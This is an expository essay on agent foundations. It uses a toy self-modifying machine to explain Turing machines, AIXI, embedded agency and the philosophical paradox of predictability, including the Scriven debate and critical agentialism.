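# Agents that can read and rewrite the machine they run on

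## Machines, agents and the line between agent and environment

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on. About the simplest example is a program that can read and change the memory of the computer it runs on. Suppose an engineer who fully understands the program and the machine predicts what memory cell 5 will hold a moment from now, and types the prediction where the program can read it. The program then writes the opposite value in cell 5, 0 if it reads 1 and 1 if it reads 0. Either prediction would turn out wrong, even though nothing random happens and the engineer overlooked no fact about the machine.

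Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they could reason. It mostly uses models in which an agent cannot read or rewrite the machine it runs on, because the agent is outside the environment and no prediction about the environment is a prediction about the agent. A concrete example of a machine helps show what those models leave out.

### Turing machines and universal machines

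Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person calculating a number with a machine that has finitely many internal states and a tape divided into squares, or cells. Each cell can bear one symbol. A head scans one cell at a time, and what the machine does next depends only on its state and the scanned symbol. A table of transition rules covers every such pair. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a rule has the form

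$$\delta(q, S) = (S', D, q')$$

When the machine is in state $q$ and scans symbol $S$, it writes $S'$ in place of $S$, moves one cell in direction $D$ (left or right) and goes into state $q'$. Two rules are enough to print 010101 and so on forever: in state $q_1$ write 0, move right and go to $q_2$; in state $q_2$ write 1, move right and go back to $q_1$. The tape is endless, and the machine can run for any length of time. The symbols on the tape, the position of the head and the internal state fully describe the machine at any moment, and Turing called them together the complete configuration.

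In a machine of this kind the rules are fixed hardware, and the head cannot read or change them. Turing devised a code that turns any table of rules into a string of letters, and designed a universal machine, $U$, that starts with the coded rules of another machine $M$ on its tape and prints whatever $M$ would have printed. $U$ works in rounds. It compares $M$'s current state and scanned symbol, recorded in one region of the tape, with the coded rules in another region until it finds the rule that applies. It marks the symbol, move and next state in that rule, writes out $M$'s next complete configuration, and begins again. $U$'s own rule table is not on the tape, but it is the same for every $M$. Everything specific to $M$ is written on the tape, and Turing remarked that one could take the rules out and exchange them for others.

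In Turing's own design, the machine could not replace its own program. He reserved every second cell of the tape for permanent figures, which the machine never erases and which included the program's coded rules. The cells in between held only rough notes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Emil Post dropped this convention in 1947, and in later textbooks a machine can write over any cell, including those that hold its program. De Mol (2018), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, traces a line from Turing's treatment of programs as data to John von Neumann's design for the stored-program computer, the kind now in general use.

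### Machine C

Machine C is a stored-program computer small enough to follow by hand. It has a sensor that reads 1 when a lamp in the room is lit and 0 when it is dark, and a motor that either turns or stands still. Its internal state is a counter holding the number of the cell whose instruction comes next. The counter runs from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0. The tape looks like this at the start:

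| Cell | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | read the sensor and write the reading in cell 4 |
| 1 | write the opposite of cell 4 in cell 5 |
| 2 | turn the motor if cell 5 holds 1, otherwise stop it |
| 3 | do nothing |
| 4 to 7 | blank |

With the lamp dark, the first round goes as follows.

1. The counter stands at 0. C reads the sensor and writes 0 in cell 4.
2. The counter stands at 1. C finds 0 in cell 4 and writes 1 in cell 5.
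3. The counter stands at 2. C finds 1 in cell 5 and turns the motor.
4. The counter stands at 3. C does nothing, and the counter returns to 0.

One step of C represents the many small head movements a universal Turing machine would make to look up and carry out one instruction. C is much too limited to be universal, but it would be universal if it had a longer tape and a richer set of instructions.

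Suppose the engineer now uses the lamp as a signal, lit for "cell 5 will hold 1" and dark for "cell 5 will hold 0". The program in the table is then the one from the opening puzzle, and it makes both predictions false. But the program is only the contents of four cells. If cell 3 holds the instruction "copy cell 6 into cell 1" and cell 6 holds the words "copy cell 4 into cell 5", the first three steps go as before. In the fourth, C overwrites its own second instruction without anyone touching the machine. From the next round on, cell 5 agrees with the lamp and the engineer's predictions come true.

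Turing called a machine automatic if its configuration completely determines every move, and set aside "choice machines", which stop at times until an outside operator makes a choice. C's tape and counter determine every step except the reading of the sensor, which depends on the lamp, so they alone don't fix C's behaviour in advance. We can widen the system to include the lamp, then the engineer's hand on the switch, and so on. Determinism is the claim that nothing is left undetermined once the system includes the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls a world deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, logically entails its state at all later times. This definition doesn't mention a predictor, and the entry distinguishes determinism from predictability.

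### Policies, utility and discounting

Machine C has inputs and outputs, so one can also describe it as an agent, but first one has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) treats a Turing machine as an agent whose environment is the tape. The agent perceives the scanned cell and acts by writing. On that reading, C's program is part of the environment. An engineer would more likely draw the line at the sensor and the motor, which puts the program inside the agent. The hardware is the same in both cases, so it does not determine where the line should go.

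Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, uses the second kind of line and keeps it fixed. In each cycle $t$, the agent sends out an action $a_t$ and the environment sends back a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history before cycle $t$ is $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard definitions. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and an environment $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. With its original program, C's policy is to turn the motor with probability 1 after a reading of 0 and with probability 0 after a reading of 1.

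What the agent is for enters as a utility function $u(h)$, which assigns a number to each history. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses this general form and obtains the reward-seeking agent as the special case in which $u(h)$ is the latest reward in $h$. Since rewards arrive over time, the agent also needs a rate of exchange between early and late ones. The usual device is a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, and the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is then

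$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right]$$

The formula adds up all future rewards, multiplying each by $\gamma$ for every cycle of delay, and averages the total over everything that might happen when $\pi$ interacts with $\nu$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten cycles away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only rescales the result, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give values between 0 and 1.

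### The universal prior and AIXI

An agent that knew $\nu$ could simply pick the policy of highest value. One that does not can spread its bets over a list of candidate environments, each with a weight $w(\nu)$, and predict with the weighted average

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$$

After each percept, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the weight of every environment. It multiplies each weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability $\xi$ assigned to it, which keeps the total weight the same. An environment that assigned the percept zero probability gets zero weight.

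That leaves the starting weights. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior puts every computable environment on the list and weights each by its simplicity:

$$w(\nu) \approx 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on a fixed universal machine. Each extra bit halves the weight. If one room takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 5, the first starts out four times as probable.

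AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that starts from this prior and plans perfectly. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing the action in cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

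The last sum in the formula runs over all programs $q$ which, on the universal machine $U$ and given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, produce exactly the percepts in question. It adds up $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$. The shortest program contributes most, so an environment gets a weight of about $2^{-K}$. The agent learns only by excluding programs that contradict the percepts received so far. The square bracket holds the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and select the best reply, in chronological order. This version weights all rewards equally until the end of the agent's life; *Quantum AIXI* (2025) states the rule with a discount factor inside the bracket.

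For example, suppose AIXI controls C's motor and two programs remain, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Under both, turning the motor earns 1 per cycle. Stopping it earns 0 under the first program and 4 under the second. In its last cycle, AIXI turns the motor, since 1 is more than the expected $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ from stopping. With two cycles left, it does better to stop the motor first. If the first program is right, AIXI earns 0, learns this, and then turns the motor for 1. If the second is right, it stops the motor both times and earns 8. The average is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 8 = 2.4$, against 2 for turning the motor twice. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it already does so when the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it.

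According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents can still do better in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a self-driving car: AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads, so it would be an unsafe driver. AIXI's behavior also depends on the choice of universal machine, because the machine determines the length of each program. Changing the machine shifts $K$ by at most a constant, but a constant in the exponent can change the weight by an enormous factor. In the motor example, a machine that makes the second program long enough will have AIXI turn the motor all its life and never find out about the 4. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves a much stronger result: for any computable policy, there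 is a universal prior under which AIXI sticks to that policy as long as the expected reward does not fall too close to zero. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to a universal machine that the theory does not specify.

AIXI is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out the rule exactly. A reduced version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) puts its computation time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. With a limit of 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

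### Dualist and embedded agents

AIXI is uncomputable, but every environment on its list is computable, so none of them contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. In the model, percepts can change what AIXI does next, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. Meulemans and colleagues call this kind of agent "decoupled" and contrast it with one that reasons about whole universes, itself included, and so has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

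*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Four things are true of Emmy but not of Alexei, and all four are true of machine C if we count its tape as part of the room.

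Emmy has no fixed input and output channels. A magnet held near C's tape can change cell 1 without any light reaching the sensor, though C's designer may think of the sensor as the only input, and C's own motor might drag the magnet there. For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can compare what different presses would yield. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is itself a fact about the world and only one of her options ever occurs.

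C is smaller than its world. Four cells of 0s and 1s have 16 possible arrangements, but the cells and a lamp together have 32, so C cannot use the cells to store a separate pattern for each state of the world, which includes C itself. Adding memory does not help, because C would have to represent that memory too. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model the environment as one unbounded computation that also simulates the agent, and prove that because the agent's internal state is finite, there are always sequences of inputs and outputs it cannot realise. Such an agent cannot use AIXI's method of considering every possible world and eliminating the refuted ones, because it may not have room to represent even one.

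She can reason about and improve herself. C can read and write cell 1 just as it can cell 4. Demski and Garrabrant see the difficulty in an agent writing to itself, because it needs some assurance that the change is an improvement by its current goals and will leave those goals intact.

Emmy is also made of the same parts as everything else. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible, but a fault in C's cell 5 is a fault in the agent. Parts of one agent can also work against each other, as when a subroutine for making money pursues money at the expense of the goal it was meant to serve. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four traits as separate. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. A world much larger than she is may also contain a second copy of her running the same program, and then it is no longer obvious which outputs are hers.

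## How a machine can defeat a prediction it is shown

Some of the predictions other people make about Emmy may reach her before she acts, and the same is true of machine C. A prediction is "revealed" if it reaches the predicted system before the predicted event. C's original program defeated revealed predictions by writing the opposite of what the lamp signalled, but this works only if C has enough time to respond.

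### Two programs for machine C

C's first step is step 0. The counter repeats every four steps, so C carries out the instruction in cell 0, which reads the sensor, at steps 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The lamp is dark until just before step 12, when the engineer predicts what cell 7 will hold at step 20 and shows C the prediction by lighting the lamp for 1 or leaving it dark for 0. The engineer doesn't change the lamp after that. Cells 4 to 7 start at 0.

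Both programs below write the opposite of the prediction in cell 7. The fast program copies the sensor reading once, and the slow one copies it twice.

| Cell | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | read the sensor and write the reading in cell 4 | read the sensor and write the reading in cell 4 |
| 1 | write the opposite of cell 5 in cell 7 | write the opposite of cell 6 in cell 7 |
| 2 | copy cell 4 into cell 5 | copy cell 5 into cell 6 |
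| 3 | do nothing | copy cell 4 into cell 5 |

Suppose C runs the fast program and the engineer lights the lamp, predicting 1.

- Up to step 11, every reading has been 0, so cell 7 holds 1.
- At step 12, C reads the lamp and writes 1 in cell 4.
- At step 13, C writes the opposite of cell 5 in cell 7. Cell 5 still holds an old 0, so cell 7 stays at 1.
- At step 14, C copies the 1 from cell 4 into cell 5.
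- At step 15, C does nothing, and at step 16 it reads the lamp again with the same result.
- At step 17, C finds 1 in cell 5 and writes 0 in cell 7.

The reaction takes five steps. Cell 7 still holds 0 at step 20, so the prediction of 1 is false. If the engineer instead predicts 0 by leaving the lamp dark, the readings never change and cell 7 continues to hold 1. That prediction is also false, and these are the only two predictions the engineer can make.

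In the slow program, the reading from step 12 reaches cell 7 only at step 21, so at step 20 the cell holds 1 whatever the lamp shows. An engineer who works this out can light the lamp and be right, although cell 7 changes to 0 immediately afterwards.

| Prediction on the lamp | Cell 7 at step 20, fast program | Cell 7 at step 20, slow program |
|---|---|---|
| lit: "it will hold 1" | 0, prediction false | 1, prediction true |
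| dark: "it will hold 0" | 1, prediction false | 1, prediction false |

The fast program cannot defeat a prediction that never reaches the sensor. Suppose the engineer lights the lamp but also writes "0" on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope. C reacts to the lamp by writing 0 in cell 7, which makes the lamp's prediction wrong and the envelope's right.

### The equation P = not-P

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and they use the term "counterpredictive device" for a device that does the opposite of any prediction it is shown. Such devices are easy to build. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes its red light when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and its green light when the prediction is "red". *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024)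 gives a program of a few lines that asks the user whether it will print "true" or "false" and then prints the other.

Let $P$ be the prediction and $A$ the action, each of them 0 or 1. In the example, $P$ is what the lamp signals at step 12 and $A$ is what cell 7 holds at step 20. Rummens and Cuypers, whose explanation of the paradox Syrakos considers mostly correct, identified two conditions that together rule out a correct prediction:

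- Revelation: $P$ reaches the predicted system in time to affect $A$.
- Counterpredictivity: if $P$ reaches the system, then $A = \text{not-}P$.

The predictor's task is to make $P$ equal to $A$. Under the two conditions this becomes

$$P = A = \text{not-}P$$

If $P$ can only be 0 or 1, not-$P$ is $1-P$. The equation $P = 1 - P$ has one solution, $P = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which no cell can hold. In this kind of step, which logicians call diagonal, one takes whatever answer a proposed method gives about a case and builds the case to do the opposite.

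Both conditions are necessary. The equation does not apply to the slow program or the sealed envelope, because the prediction reaches cell 7 too late or never. The program that copies the lamp's signal meets the revelation condition but has $A = P$, so either prediction remains correct when shown.

The equation contains no facts about C's construction, so knowing more about C does not help. Nor does it help for the engineer to work out what C will do in reply to the first prediction and announce that instead. Lewis and Richardson point out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that it makes no difference how often a predictor reverses the prediction before announcing it, because the reaction is to the final version.

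### Why a faster predictor does not help

Perhaps the engineer only needs to be faster than C. The engineer expects C to defeat "1" and switches to "0", then foresees C's reaction to that and switches back, and so on. If each move takes time, whoever moves last wins.

Suppose the engineer may change the lamp at any time before step 20. The fast program takes its last useful reading at step 12, since the reading from step 16 does not reach cell 7 until step 21. So the engineer can wait until step 13, see that cell 7 will hold 1 at step 20, and light the lamp. The prediction comes true, but only because C no longer has time to react, and C's reaction time can always be shortened. A program that writes the opposite of cell 4 directly in cell 7 can still use the reading from step 16, and running C on a faster clock shortens the reaction time further. If the device is quick enough, the engineer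 has to wait so long that the "prediction" is hardly more than an observation.

Setting a deadline for the prediction closes this loophole. If it must be on the lamp by step 12, the engineer can revise it any number of times beforehand, but only one version is on the lamp at step 12. The fast program then has eight steps to reverse it and needs five. Even infinite speed would not help the engineer, because no value satisfies $P = \text{not-}P$ and the revisions would alternate between 1 and 0 without end.

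### Devices that work out the prediction themselves

All this depends on requiring the engineer to show C the prediction. One might object that the engineer should keep quiet, since psychologists never supposed that they could announce every prediction to its subject and still be right. Scriven (1965) tried to answer this objection in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* with a case in which nobody reveals anything. The subject knows what information the predictor has, works out the prediction independently, and then does something else.

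The subject has at least two options and must care more about surprising the predictor than about which option it is. Let $\bar{u}_i$ be the value to the subject of option $i$ if the predictor foresees it, and $u$ the extra value of a surprise. Scriven's condition is

$$u > \max \bar{u}_i - \min \bar{u}_i$$

If a subject's two options are worth 5 and 3, any bonus above 2 for doing what was not predicted makes it prefer the worse option when the better one is predicted. The subject must also be able to work out everything the predictor's information implies about its choice before it has to choose.

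Suppose the information correctly implies that the subject will take option $m$. The subject draws the same conclusion, knows that the predictor has drawn it, and takes another option, so the implication was false after all. Scriven concludes that the information implies either something false about the choice or nothing about it, so the predictor cannot rationally reach a correct prediction. A lucky guess doesn't count, because the predictor would have no grounds for confidence in it. Scriven thought this problem went deeper than the trouble with announced predictions: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

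Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had relied on an unstated premise. To defeat the prediction, the subject (their "avoider") must finish duplicating the predictor's calculation. But the predictor's failure is significant only if the predictor also has enough computing power to finish, and it must take into account everything the avoider will do, including the duplication. How much calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does.

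Suppose that following someone else's calculation always takes one step more than the calculation itself. An avoider with 1,001 steps escapes a predictor with 1,000. A predictor with 1,002 steps catches that avoider, and an avoider with 1,003 escapes that predictor. For both to finish, each would need more steps than the other. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to believe it. Without it, the argument shows only that every predictor has some avoider who escapes, whereas Scriven wanted a single avoider whom no possible predictor could catch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* (2006) compares the pairing to a riddle about which of two people is the smartest if each is smarter than everyone else.

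Scriven could instead assume an avoider who can calculate without limit and who puts off the choice until the calculation is done. Lewis and Richardson answer that if avoiders can be unlimited, so can predictors, and that the two would then never stop calculating, because each would be following the other. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

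This seems a good objection to Scriven, but it does not apply to machine C, which reads a lamp instead of duplicating anyone's calculation. Its five steps are enough to defeat a predictor of any power. As Ismael says of devices like this, what matters is that the prediction comes before the reaction in the causal order. However, C wins only if the predictor follows a rule, whereas Scriven's avoider was supposed to win without one.

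### External and embedded predictability

The parties to the debate agree that a working counterpredictive device falsifies any prediction revealed to it in time, that an ordinary deterministic machine can be such a device, and that more knowledge or computing power would not make the revealed prediction correct. Scriven argued against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls predictive determinism, the claim that everything is foreseeable. He did not reject determinism itself, which he took to mean that every choice can be explained afterwards, by exact laws if need be, even if no one could have predicted it.

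Distinguishing two kinds of predictability helps explain why a predictor who knows the past completely can fail even if the past leaves only one possible future. A universe is externally predictable if an observer outside it, who knew its complete state and its laws, could predict every event in it. It has embedded predictability if some part of it could do so.

Suppose the engineer has a fixed habit of looking for a prediction that will come true when shown, and leaving the lamp dark if there isn't one. With the fast program there isn't one, so the lamp stays dark, which counts as predicting 0, and cell 7 holds 1 at step 20. Both the wrong prediction and the result are determined, because the engineer's habit is as much a part of the world's earlier state as the contents of C's cells. An outside observer can calculate both. So can the engineer, who may know that cell 7 will hold 1 but cannot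 show that prediction on the lamp without making it false.

In symbols, let $U_0$ be the state of the universe at some earlier time. In a deterministic universe it fixes both the prediction and the action:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0)$$

The functions $g$ and $h$ come from the laws of nature. An outside observer makes a separate prediction $P^*$ and has to satisfy $P^* = A$. This is always possible, because $P^*$ occurs in neither of the other equations. The engineer has to satisfy $P = A$, a third equation for two quantities whose values the first two equations already determine. This third equation may hold, but determinism doesn't guarantee it, and it always fails for a counterpredictive device.

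No device could defeat the outside observer's prediction this way. It would have to make $A = \text{not-}P^*$, but $P^*$ equals $A$ by definition, so $A$ would have to be the opposite of itself.

The distinction also shows where Scriven's proof goes wrong. If the predictor has complete information about the state of the universe and its laws, that information implies which option the subject takes, whether or not anyone works it out. But working it out is an event, and it may affect what the predictor is trying to predict.

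Usually such effects are too small to matter. In Ismael's examples, one can predict tides in New Zealand without disturbing them, but people act on predictions about elections and stock markets. Something other than the predicted object can also react to the prediction. Scriven imagines a forecast of a comet's return that prompts people to intercept and destroy the comet. Even one failure refutes embedded predictability, which requires a part of the universe that can predict *every* event in the universe. A colleague with a sealed envelope can predict C, but if a second device reads what the colleague writes and does the opposite, the colleague cannot predict that device in writing.

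### Whether anyone inside could know the complete state

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows every force and the position of everything in nature, and to which the future is as plain as the past. Many readers have taken this to mean that part of a deterministic world could predict everything if it were well-informed enough. Ismael calls such a part a natural oracle. Connecting one to a counterpredictive device would be like telling someone about a future event they can still prevent, the same situation as a time traveller trying to kill their grandfather. Ordinary deterministic physics doesn't produce that kind of loop, so Ismael looks for the reason a natural oracle cannot exist.

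In Newton's physics, the reason is that a list of facts never includes the fact that it is complete. Suppose the engineer knows the contents of every cell, the position of the counter, and the state of the lamp and everything else in the room. A strong magnet next door could still be about to change cell 7. To deduce what cell 7 will hold, the engineer also needs to know that nothing else is acting on it, and no amount of further observation can establish that.

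In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so whenever a prediction comes before its event, the predictor cannot have observed everything that could influence the event. Suppose the engineer makes a prediction one second before the event, and at that moment a light flashes 290,000 kilometres away. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so the flash will arrive just before the event and can affect the outcome, but no signal from it could have reached the engineer in time for the prediction.

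Ismael concludes that only the complete state of the world determines what happens later. No set of earlier events that a part of the world could gather and pass on is enough.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that the predictor could guess. After a long survey, the engineer might assume that the list of facts is complete, and be right. The engineer would then have the correct state without knowing that it was correct, and the device would still defeat the resulting prediction. An inhabitant of some worlds might also be able to know that a list is complete. Dorst imagines a world that is a finite grid with labelled edges and simple rules, like those of Conway's Game of Life, where an inhabitant could visit every square. Dorst also suspects that the argument proves too much, because if nobody inside the world can know that a list is complete, then nobody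 can know that there are no gold cubes of more than 100,000 tonnes.

I think that Dorst is right that ignorance cannot be the whole explanation.

Even if Machine C's engineer knows everything there is to know, the engineer has no correct prediction to show. Ismael has a further explanation that does cover this case. When the predictor must reveal the result, every route from the data to the event passes through the prediction, so the prediction interferes with the event it describes. This is the equation $P = \text{not-}P$ in causal terms, and it does not depend on the argument about complete states.

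### Whether the laws of nature explain the failure

Dorst asks what stops a predictor who has guessed the complete state from also guessing the laws, calculating correctly and being right. Dorst answers that the laws are not yet there to be guessed. According to Humeanism, a view named after David Hume, laws summarize everything that happens in the history of the world rather than govern it. The prediction and the device's reaction are part of that history, so they help determine what the laws are. Dorst compares the predictor to someone who has to name a tune by playing a note on the same piano, when the note becomes part of the tune and changes it. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, had used the paradox to support a similar view before turning to the argument about complete states.

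Dorst acknowledges that this explanation also requires there to be no facts yet about the future, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. If such facts already existed, so would the complete summary, and a predictor could guess it. Dorst also grants that the impossibility may not need an explanation, and argues only that we should prefer to have one.

Syrakos offers a much simpler explanation, using a row of five dominoes and a heavy block. With the block in the nearer of two slots, it props up the last domino, which stays standing when the others fall. With the block in the farther slot, the last domino falls too. The predictor must put the block in the nearer slot to predict "it will fall" and in the farther slot to predict "it will stand", so both predictions are bound to fail. Without the word "prediction", the task is to prop up the last domino and have it fall, or to leave it unsupported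 and have it stand. Nobody would expect a law of nature to permit either, or think that their impossibility reveals something hidden about determinism.

Syrakos then puts the predictor inside the system. The predictor is now a computer that simulates everything in a closed room, including itself, and moves the block according to the result. To simulate the block's movement, the computer needs the final result, which it has not yet worked out. It could start from a provisional answer and correct it, but "fall" leads to "stand" and "stand" leads back to "fall".

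This seems to answer Dorst's question as well. The complete state includes the predictor and the rule for revealing the result. No calculation from that state can be complete, correct and faithfully revealed all at once. Dorst assumes that the calculation is all three, which leaves only the laws to blame. It is hard to see what more there is to explain about the dominoes, though Dorst might say that this answer merely restates the impossibility.

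### Popper, Gijsbers and the limits of self-prediction

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics limits what a machine can predict, because the machine is itself a physical system. One of his arguments is that a machine cannot have complete and up-to-date information about itself, since describing itself keeps changing what it has to describe. Another uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a machine could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question of this kind about itself. But a designer could make the machine respond to all such questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict. The argument about self-description is harder to dismiss, but it applies to a predictor that lacks information, and the engineer facing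 machine C does not lack it.

Syrakos agrees with Popper that complete self-prediction is impossible, even for a computer with no contrary program, but one of his arguments is incomplete. It supposes that after $t$ seconds a computer's memory represents its own state at $2t$. The state at $2t$ represents the state at $4t$, which represents the state at $8t$, and so on, so Syrakos concludes that a finite memory would have to hold infinite information. But an isolated deterministic machine with a finite memory has only finitely many possible states, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle for ever, and a finite description can cover its whole future. Syrakos has a stronger argument that when a computer simulates itself step by step, the simulation cannot run ahead of the computer.

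Victor Gijsbers holds that the paradox of predictability has a purely logical root, the halting problem. Suppose a program $H$ could determine whether any given program would ever stop. One could then write a program that applies $H$ to its own code, runs for ever if $H$ outputs "it stops", and stops if $H$ outputs "it runs for ever". $H$ would be wrong about that program, so no such $H$ can exist. Dorst notes that this argument has the same structure as the paradox, and the crucial step in both is diagonal.

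However, as Syrakos objects, the halting problem is about what a program will *ever* do, over an unlimited number of steps. Its state after a trillion steps can be computed by running it for a trillion steps. What cell 7 holds at step 20 is decidable in the same way, and anyone can check it with a pencil. Undecidability may prevent prediction in other versions of the paradox, but it cannot be what defeats the engineer here, since the engineer can calculate the right answer and just cannot display it.

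### Belief, choice and free will

Donald MacKay, a physicist who turned to the study of the brain, argued that even if the brain is deterministic, no one is logically bound to believe a prediction of their own choice before they make it. Suppose a scientist has worked out from the present state of someone's brain what that person is about to choose. Believing the prediction would change the chooser's brain, and the prediction did not allow for that change. The scientist might find another prediction that would be correct if the chooser believed it. But its correctness would then depend on the belief, so a chooser who did not believe it would not be making a mistake. For this reason, MacKay called the choice logically indeterminate.

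Landsberg and Evans, whose analysis Syrakos considers the clearest in the literature, rejected this. MacKay's argument counts a prediction as true only if it would remain true whether or not the chooser learned of it and believed it. Ordinary truth doesn't require that. The "0" in the sealed envelope was true, although it would have been false if the engineer had put it on the lamp. Even on MacKay's own terms, the argument has a gap, because learning of a prediction changes the chooser's brain but need not change the choice. Under the slow program, cell 7 holds 1 at step 20 whatever C reads, and many human choices are probably just as unaffected by predictions. For example, someone told that they will not jump out of the window has good reason to believe it.

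Still, when a choice does depend on what the chooser believes about it, a prediction made without accounting for that belief cannot replace deciding. Ismael goes further and says there is a good case that our freedom consists in this ability to decide and to defy any prediction of our decision that is revealed to us. Rummens and Cuypers more cautiously suggest that people in a deterministic world have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over revealed predictions, and can go along with them or not depending on the circumstances. Takács argues that the paradox makes self-prediction objectively impossible for any physical agent, and that if scientific determinism excludes free will, then refuting determinism is a necessary condition for free will.

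Machine C counts against any strong version of these claims. It can defy every prediction that reaches it in time, using three working instructions and an idle one. So the ability to defy predictions is not enough for free will. It doesn't seem necessary either, since a person who helps a neighbour, just as everyone predicted, may do so freely. Syrakos believes in free will and thinks it incompatible with determinism, but denies that the paradox supports either side. If an arrangement of dominoes can defy a prediction, then a person's ability to do so is no evidence that their brain is exempt from the laws of physics.

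## What it means for an agent to run on a computer it can inspect and alter

The engineer looks at machine C from outside, but an agent might read C's tape and records and come to suspect that C is the computer it runs on. Jessica Taylor, a researcher in agent foundations, has worked out what that suspicion would mean and how the agent could disprove it. Taylor calls the underlying view critical agentialism.

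### Starting from the agent

Most theories of rational choice start with physics, use it to predict the results of each action, and then define an agent as something that chooses actions for their expected results. Taylor instead starts with an agent that can observe, compute and act, and gives physical claims their meaning by stating what the agent could do to refute them. Popper had proposed refutability as the mark of a scientific hypothesis.

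If the claim "if I turn the motor, I will see the lamp go out" is false, the agent can show this by turning the motor and watching the lamp. A finite list of such claims is refutable too, so the agent can have meaningful beliefs about every option open to it, even though it will take only one. Causal claims about the outside world work the same way. An agent can refute "if someone strikes this match, it will light" only if it is able to strike the match, rather than just watch.

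To show what a law of nature can mean to an agent, Taylor imagines one that picks a height, drops an object from it, and gets a printout of the object's height at every millisecond, to the nearest millimetre. Under constant gravity, an object dropped from 1,000 millimetres should be at about 951 after a tenth of a second. A clearly different figure would refute the law, but only for drops in this apparatus. The agent cannot test whether gravity is constant everywhere, so for this agent that claim has a precise meaning only in the cases it can check.

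### Why "I will take action f()" cannot be a law

Let $f$ be a computable function that takes no input and returns an action. For example, $f()$ could be "turn the motor" if 91 is prime and "stop the motor" if it isn't. An agent that believes "I will take action $f()$" can work out that 91 is 7 times 13, conclude that $f()$ is "stop the motor", and turn the motor instead. Whatever $f$ is, an agent with time to compute it can do something else. Taylor concludes that "I will take action $f()$" does not hold as a law, because the agent can falsify it at will. This is the same diagonal step as before, except that the agent now makes the prediction itself and does not need to be shown a lamp.

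The argument rules out very little, because determinism doesn't require predictability. As one reader objected, the universe itself might be the only thing able to compute the action, and it might not finish before the action happens. Taylor argues only against the stronger idea that a known, computable function necessarily determines what the agent does.

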